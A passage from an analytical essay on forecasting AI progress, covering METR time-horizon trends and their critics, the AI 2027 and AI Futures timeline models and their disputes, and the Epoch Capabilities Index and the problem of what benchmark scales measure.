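Another objection is that METR holds AI to a standard that people do not meet. On the longer tasks in the original study, 286 of 558 timed human attempts succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks at which AI succeeds more often than people do. The proposed horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period, and would reach human level around 2026 or 2027.

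But Kwa says the people METR timed often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so their success rate is a poor estimate of what skilled people can do. The proposed horizon is also where two falling curves cross, and when their slopes are similar, a small change in either curve moves the crossing point a long way. This could make growth look faster than it is.

### How realistic the tasks are

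The best-known criticism of the chart is *Against the METR graph*, published by the news site Transformer. It notes that people share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, and objects that the tasks are too unrealistic to support that claim.

METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and require no knowledge of an organization's history or priorities. Kwa adds that benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that AI cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could favor the kinds of work where AI is improving fastest.

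Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of realism by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work and whether resources are limited. AI did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length. But it improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

METR also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software repairs. The time horizon again grew exponentially, with an even shorter doubling time. The doubling time may be shorter partly because the benchmark's task lengths are estimates for people who already know the code, which could understate how long the easier repairs would take an outsider. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, AI did about as well as its time horizon predicted when task length was based on how long contractors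 took, rather than maintainers.

If the gap between clean and messy work stays constant, it delays the forecast without changing the trend. Suppose horizons on real work are ten times shorter than on METR's tasks. Growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, so real work would lag by about a year at the recent rate and about two years at the earlier one. This is METR's strongest reply to its critics, but it fails if the gap is widening. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google.

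METR's evidence for a constant gap is also limited. Even its messier tasks were self-contained and automatically scored. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out much slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. In a later study, METR judged AI's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, and the results dropped substantially.

### Tasks that need judgment

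The November 2026 update included tasks that no program can grade. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the systems rated the quality of philosophical arguments. Compared with fixing bugs, both tasks are closer to deciding what research is worth doing.

AI did much worse on these. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarized in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, and AI was worse than people at rating arguments. AI had still improved at test design. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than being useful to METR's own researchers.

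These ratings cannot go on the same chart as the 27-hour horizon. Two ratings a year apart show improvement, but they give no doubling time, and a person's opinion of a design has no natural unit like hours. Designing a good test might take an expert two days, but that time has little to do with why one design is useful and another is not. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been skeptical of forecasts of rapid AI progress, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on work like this will remain hard to establish.

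## Timeline models built on task length

METR's projection gives a date for AI that can finish month-long tasks, but not for AI that could replace a company's programmers. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast that tried to estimate the second date. The forecast was meant to show why the dates in *AI 2027*, the group's month-by-month scenario, were plausible. In that scenario, AI automates coding in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year.

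In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods, "time horizon extension" and "benchmarks and gaps", to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI system that can do all of a company's coding for AI research. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, and each copy would work 30 times as fast as the company's best research engineer.

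### Extending the horizon

Time horizon extension starts from METR's 80% horizon in March 2025 and continues the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. A simulation draws most of the inputs from wide ranges. These are the middle values:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | Judgment, weighing measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
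| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Lifland 45%, Jurkovic 40% | Judgment |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Lifland 10 years, Jurkovic 1.5 months | Judgment |
| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap enough | 4 months | Judgment, informed by price trends |
| Lead of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months | Judgment |
| Speedup of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | Lifland 8.5 times, Jurkovic 5.5 times | Judgment |

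Only the first row is a measurement. The two forecasters disagreed most about the horizon needed. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough if it were measured on a company's real work, using its best engineers' times as the baseline. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and the people METR timed were less expert. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought a system with a one-month horizon could automate much of AI research with a little human help.

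Both count working time, so ten years is 20,000 hours and a month and a half is 240. At a constant pace, n doublings take 4.5 × n months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before,

months for n doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

Ignoring the last three rows of the table, this gives four dates:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% shorter |
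|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 9.9 | Late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Using Lifland's threshold instead of Jurkovic's delays the forecast date by 29 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only 8 months if it keeps shrinking. Switching from a constant to a shrinking doubling time makes the date 15 months earlier under Jurkovic's threshold and three years earlier under Lifland's.

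Both simulations had a median in 2027. Lifland's, August 2027, is earlier than either date in his row, mainly because the simulation also models AI speeding up AI research in the meantime.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which lists the differences between a benchmark and real work instead of combining them into one threshold. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems whose solutions METR scores for quality. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best human would average about 1.5 with eight hours for each problem. The best AI system had scored about 0.6. They fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

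That curve contributed little to the forecast. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 forecast, pointing out that with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5. The simulation did not use the curve's date, because each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. In their December 2025 reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo "basically agree" that the RE-Bench step had no point, and say this was due to lack of time.

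The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to get from a system that had mastered RE-Bench to a superhuman coder. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
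| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time horizon accounts for 18 of Lifland's 42.5 months and only about 13 of FutureSearch's 75. Most of the other gaps have little data behind them. Lifland estimated the gap for lack of feedback by combining three guessed ranges with a chatbot's help. The method's median forecasts were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

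*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has passed the old ones. A reply in the same discussion is that it was usually clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would be nowhere near enough, with the acknowledged exception of chess, which people once thought would be enough. The "anything else" row allows for undiscovered gaps, and the estimates for it differ by a factor of five.

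### Why doublings might get shorter

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland and Kokotajlo's main argument for superexponential growth, which Kwa also finds persuasive, is that the curve has to steepen at some point if AI is ever to have an infinite time horizon.

This is a good reason to expect steepening eventually, but not to expect it at a horizon of 15 minutes or at a rate of 10% per doubling. The argument also depends on how one defines the horizon. METR measures how often AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than people do. The 80% horizon is therefore infinite only if AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length, and even a system that outperforms everyone may not do that.

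Lifland also argues that later doublings of task length should need less new ability than earlier ones. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, which is different for every field. When tasks are much longer, such as 1,000 years, doubling their length mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and a system that is good at these skills can use them repeatedly.

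Long projects may also require things that short ones don't, such as remembering why a team made a decision a year earlier. Lifland's coding experience suggested that doublings would become substantially easier somewhere between task lengths of weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of each doubling without looking at what this implied for the model, his answers suggested that the model's curve steepened too early.

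### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

titotal's most striking objection was to the curve's form. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore reaches infinity in December 2028, and it does so whether AI starts at 15 minutes or at 15 nanoseconds.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That answers the nanosecond example. But the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on the length of the first doubling and on how much shorter each doubling is than the last, and nobody had measured the 10% used for the second number. At 5%, the date would be September 2032. At 8% it would be November 2029, and at 15% September 2027. Lifland had already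 replaced the fixed 10% with a range in May 2025.

titotal also ran the published model backward to see whether it matched the past. It did not. Its superexponential curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly, and it implied that AI had once made AI research slower than having no AI at all. The cause was a bug in how the code filled in AI's effect on research between the present and the milestone. Lifland put the speedup at 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 at the milestone. He had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole speedup, giving √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06.

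Fixing the bug pushed the median forecast nine months further into the future. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, though Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that this was partly luck, since they had not tested the fit before publishing. The exponential curve fit the earliest models worse after the fix.

A better fit to METR's data would not have settled the forecast, because very different curves fit the data about equally well. titotal showed this by fitting two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 data points. By 2030, the horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that people can draw many different lines through the data. They also apologized for a graph they had shared widely as an illustration of *AI 2027*, which had its own coding error and did not come from the forecasting model.

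They defended building the model by saying that "the alternative to modeling is vibes". Lifland addressed problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few he had found himself. These changes moved the horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, with hardly any new evidence about AI. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The largest of the changes he made in May added 13 months by allowing for software research getting harder as it advances.

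### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The new model projects effective compute from forecasts of physical computing power, research staff and the help that AI gives them. It assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute rather than on the date. The forecaster picks the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the model calculates how much effective compute AI needs to reach it and when a company will have that much. Later stages of the model cover "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

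With Lifland's inputs, the new model's dates were roughly three to five years later than the old one's, largely because partly automated research speeds up progress much less in the new model. The trend still steepens, with each doubling of task length typically needing 8% less growth in effective compute than the last. Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this setting alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

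*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) shows how the curve and the threshold each affect a forecast. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update switched to METR's revised test and added newer models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

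Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that shortens the forecast by about six months, or less if later doublings are shorter. So perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's change of about 18 months came from the lower threshold, and most of the rest from a faster curve.

Later evidence made the threshold even harder to choose. According to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, the 50% horizon seems to be about 20 times longer on large software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at Kokotajlo's pace, so a threshold of "one year" means little unless the forecaster specifies the tasks.

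### METR's simpler model

Kwa's model tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and does not use time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Human researchers do only the remaining tasks, so automation multiplies their effective number by 1/(1 − f). This factor is 2 if AI does half the tasks and 100 if it does 99% of them.

The model's core is a logistic curve linking automation to effective compute:

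f / (1 − f) = (E / H)^v

E is the effective compute of the best AI system, H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v controls how quickly automation increases as E grows. A second equation gives the pace of software improvement, which rises with effective labor and physical compute and falls as improvements become harder to find.

Kwa's inputs are mostly educated guesses. He assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that physical compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, these growth rates raise effective compute 13-fold a year. The least certain input is v, which determines how much more effective compute is needed to increase automation. Across Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times more effective compute.

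Holding growth at 13-fold a year shows what this range does to the date:

| Starting from 50% automation | Fast end of Kwa's range | Middle | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to 90% | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Years to 99% | 2.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Years to 99.9% | 4.0 | 7.7 | 11.3 |

These figures are not the full model's forecasts, because in that model automation speeds up research and growth in physical compute slows after 2029. But they show that a model without time horizons still has the threshold problem. With the middle value, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% adds 2.7 years. At 99%, uncertainty about the curve's slope makes a difference of almost five years.

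The full model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa made several cautious assumptions: automation never reaches 100%, growth is never superexponential without a matching surge in inputs, and progress on automated tasks can't make up for the tasks left to people. He still expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. He puts little weight on the exact year, and doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

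### Forecasting from uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted some of the same criticisms. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagree about how much the trend should steepen. Lifland and his colleagues kept the method but added two others, one based on revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's work.

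They prefer uplift, and offer a simple version with three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the gain above 1:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 now and will be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every 5 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

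| Inputs | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Milestone is an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

The threshold matters much less here than it did for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure the full AI Futures Model gives, adds less than four months to the forecast. In the 2025 forecast, time horizons growing at a constant pace would reach Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds 29 months apart.

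Most of the uncertainty is now about current AI uplift. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey found an average of 4. Using 1.2 instead of 4 moves the forecast date by almost 20 months. Uncertainty about uplift is still an improvement over uncertainty about the horizon an Automated Coder will need, because researchers can measure current uplift better, while no experiment in 2026 could reveal that horizon.

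The doubling time is also partly a matter of judgment. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would make the doubling time look too short only if they exaggerated the gain by a growing factor.

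### Revenue and the August forecasts

For the revenue method, the forecasters linked the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. They expected revenue growth to slow, and used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

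Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it is less informative about coding. It also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. A company could reach the chosen revenue by selling a useful assistant to most of the world's offices without automating its own engineers' work.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

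The forecasters also adjusted the model's output for things it leaves out. Their medians for the Automated Coder over the year were:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave January 2029. Lifland's 80% range still ran from June 2027 to October 2070, partly because he allowed for mistakes in the model and for a shortage of training data.

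### The November 2026 forecast

The forecasts moved again less than three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder, and a company that reached it would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

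Their largest single reason was an estimate of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, not a benchmark result. METR had put that pace at about twice the historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

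They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

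Unlike the simple extrapolations, the AI Futures Model includes further speedup from automation. But its February date comes from the few runs that matched METR's estimate, and those runs have unusual inputs. Most start with AI that already has the research taste of a typical human researcher. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the date became later.

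They had several hypotheses about why the model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. Until they can explain the error, the filtered date depends on a model that failed an important test and on an estimate that METR considered very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

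## Combining many benchmarks into one index

The revenue method in the August 2026 forecasts depended on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the index to track AI progress over a longer period than any single benchmark can cover before it saturates. Most older models score close to 0% on a test hard enough to separate today's models, so measuring a longer trend requires combining easy tests with hard ones.

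### How stitching works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind paid for the work. They give every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The formula closely resembles the Elo rating formula, with a benchmark in place of the second player.

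A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. An invented example with two tests and three models shows how this makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

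The scale needs a starting point, so let the easy test have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88%, so its capability is 2. If the hard test also has a slope of 1, B's score of 27% on it means that its difficulty is one unit above B's capability, at 3. Model C scores 73% on the hard test, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are about 5% for A on the hard test and about 98% for C on the easy one.

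But these scores don't determine the hard test's slope. If the slope were 2, model C's capability would be 3, and if it were 0.5, C's capability would be 6. Scores from a fourth model on both tests would determine the slope. Because the method needs this kind of overlap, Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores. They still had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

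### Trends and false alarms

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year since 2023 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Leaving out random sets of benchmarks barely changed this rate. Extending the trend gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

To interpret that number, they compared capabilities with METR's time horizons. Capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. The 2028 forecast converts to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which would be 48 weeks of 40 hours. The conversion also magnifies errors, because a difference of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon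 by about 45%.

They also checked what the method would have predicted in September 2024. A straight line drawn then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just afterward. They deliberately picked a difficult starting date, so the result is fairly good, but it is only one test over one year.

Ho and colleagues hoped the index could also give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If real accelerations occurred in one period out of ten and the method caught them all, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

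When applied to real scores, the method showed that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just under the chosen alarm threshold of 2.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its public index, which it updates with new scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, from old language exams to freelance work and hacking. Epoch AI adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and known mistakes in the answer keys. For instance, it found mistakes in 43% of the problems in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath.

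An example in Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what the slope does. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Model's index value | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI calculates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best earlier models. At the recent pace, WeirdML would stay informative for two and a half years and ARC-AGI for about eleven months.

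A single number hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models did better on the image benchmark. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore provides separate indexes for areas such as mathematics and software engineering.

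Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that companies train for particular tests, by comparing benchmarks that companies report in their own publications with ones they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This result is reassuring about training for particular tests, but the comparison would not reveal a gap between performance on benchmarks in general and performance on real work.

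### Equal steps and equal gains

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a change in the slope of the trend as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. Both readings require the index to measure the gaps between models correctly, as well as their order.

Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores can roughly rank models and show when AI reaches a milestone, but can't show how much AI's abilities have improved. The scores depend on which tasks the designers included, and a cluster of tasks at one level of difficulty makes progress through that level look fast. On FrontierMath's main set of 300 problems, a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. That could come from a large improvement in mathematical ability, or from one new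 skill that 60 similar problems happened to require.

The same objection applies to an index. Suppose its value is 100 in one year, 110 in the next and 130 in the third. Progress seems to have doubled its pace. Here are the same results on two other scales:

| Year | Index | log₂((index − 90) / 10) | 1 − 10 / (index − 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 130 | 2 | 0.75 |

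All three scales put the years in the same order, but progress speeds up on the first, is steady on the second and slows down on the third. Knowing only which model is better gives no reason to prefer one scale over the others.

Epoch AI's index uses more information than the ranking, but its spacing comes from the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. On such a curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% takes one unit of capability, as does going from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the first rise takes about one and a half times as much capability as the second. The two versions fitted the scores about equally well, so the data do not show which spacing is right.

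The choice of curve probably matters little for the broad trend, since every model's capability depends on several tests. Changes in the tests are a greater concern. The method that Ho and colleagues used detects the acceleration in April 2024, and more than half of the benchmarks they used came out that month or later. In the invented example, using a slope of 1 for a hard test whose true slope was 2 would double the apparent gain from model B to model C. If the program made a similar mistake with the newer benchmarks, steady progress would seem to speed up when they arrived. Leaving out benchmarks at random would not expose the problem, because the remaining ones would still be split between old and new.

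WeirdML offers a partial check because the test stayed the same throughout, and Epoch AI found no acceleration on it. This result is consistent with changing tests having created the speedup elsewhere. It is also consistent with a real speedup limited to the skills companies were training, since WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI could also have missed a change because it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

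Adding more benchmarks may not solve the problem either. Lizka suspects that designers tend to build tests that distinguish between the models available at the time, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

People's impressions of new models can't establish whether the index spaces them correctly. In a version of the index that goes back further, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored about 1 unit above GPT-4, yet many people found the jump to GPT-5 less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, but they also warn that their estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

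### Hours, compute and money

One reply is to convert the index into a measure with its own units, such as time horizons. Lizka is more comfortable with time horizons because an hour is the same length anywhere on the chart. Epoch AI found that five index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

Claude Opus 4.6 provides a rough check on the conversion from index scores to time horizons. It scored five points above GPT-5, which had a horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's revised test, so the conversion predicts a horizon of about seven hours for Opus 4.6. METR estimated about 12 hours, but with so much uncertainty that the conversion could be right or far too low. Epoch AI has since added METR's horizons to the index, so agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence.

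Measuring progress in hours also cannot show which increases are equal gains in ability. If each added hour is an equal gain, going from a 12-hour horizon to a 27-hour one was a bigger advance than all the progress that led to 12 hours. If each doubling is an equal gain, the same increase was only a little more than one doubling among many.

Compute is another candidate. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute when the training method stays the same. On average, a year of progress at the frontier raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by about 26. Estimates from single families range from about 16 to almost 100. The conversion assumes that extra compute has the same effect on every company's models, at every size, as it had on a few Llama models. It also depends on how the index spaces its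 scores, because the researchers measured the effect of compute in index units.

Economic measures have the clearest connection to what people care about, and Lizka recommends paying more attention to AI's economic effects and to how much people will pay for it. But revenue also depends on prices, so it can fall while AI improves. Lizka also notes that economic measures lag behind the technology and are harder to collect.

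### Forecasting without natural units

Lizka advises against ever extending trend lines on ordinary benchmark charts. This advice goes too far if the aim is only to predict future scores, because the date when the best model reaches 80% on WeirdML doesn't depend on the scale the forecaster uses.

The scale still affects the forecast, because forecasters tend to extend trends in straight lines. In the example with values of 100, 110 and 130, repeating the last step gives a fourth-year index of 150 on the first scale, 170 on the second and infinity on the third. Forecasters can check which forecast was closest once they have the fourth year's results, but no result can establish that two steps were equally large gains in ability.

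Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier scores and tested how well each predicted later ones. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall for the three measures that had accelerated, including the index. Several steepening curves also did well, so the test could not establish a precise growth rate.

Epoch AI fitted its line for reasoning models to those that set records, up to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. By September 1 the line had risen to about 165, but no later model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Fable 5. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the best score in mid-November 2025 was 3.6 points below the same line, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached the line four weeks later.

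The line reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new record-setting model. Based on the slopes in Epoch AI's example, a model at 170 should score about 88% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI. Anyone can check those predictions without deciding what an index point means. Forecasters have no similarly tested curve relating index values to the ability to do a whole job.

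## Why skill on tests may not carry over to other work

Without such a curve, most forecasters assume AI that does well on tests will do comparably well at other things. Philosophers and computer scientists disputed that assumption long before language models existed.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers were wrong to treat every improvement in their programs, however trivial, as progress toward true AI. They imagined a continuum running from their first programs to that goal, a mistake Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to calling the first monkey's climb up a tree an early stage of the moon landing.

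In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists the same mistake first among four fallacies that lead people to expect human-level AI too soon. People had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as steps toward something much larger. Dreyfus and Mitchell both see the unexpected obstacle as common sense, the everyday understanding that people use without noticing.

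The argument assumes that general intelligence requires something that success at narrow tasks does not necessarily produce, and that nobody understands this missing element well enough to tell whether an advance brings AI closer to it. The history of AI gives some support to both assumptions. In the 1980s, companies invested in expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists had written down. These programs often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that was not in the rules.

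But the monkey comparison is persuasive only because everyone knows that trees do not reach the moon. In 2021, nobody had comparable knowledge about language models. Deep Blue's methods never spread far beyond board games, while developers built on GPT-3's approach and got models that write software and prove theorems. It was already clear in 2021 that GPT-3, unlike Deep Blue, could attempt tasks its developers had not prepared it for. The first-step fallacy is a good reason to infer little from one impressive result, but it doesn't show that such results never lead further.

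### Skill that developers can buy

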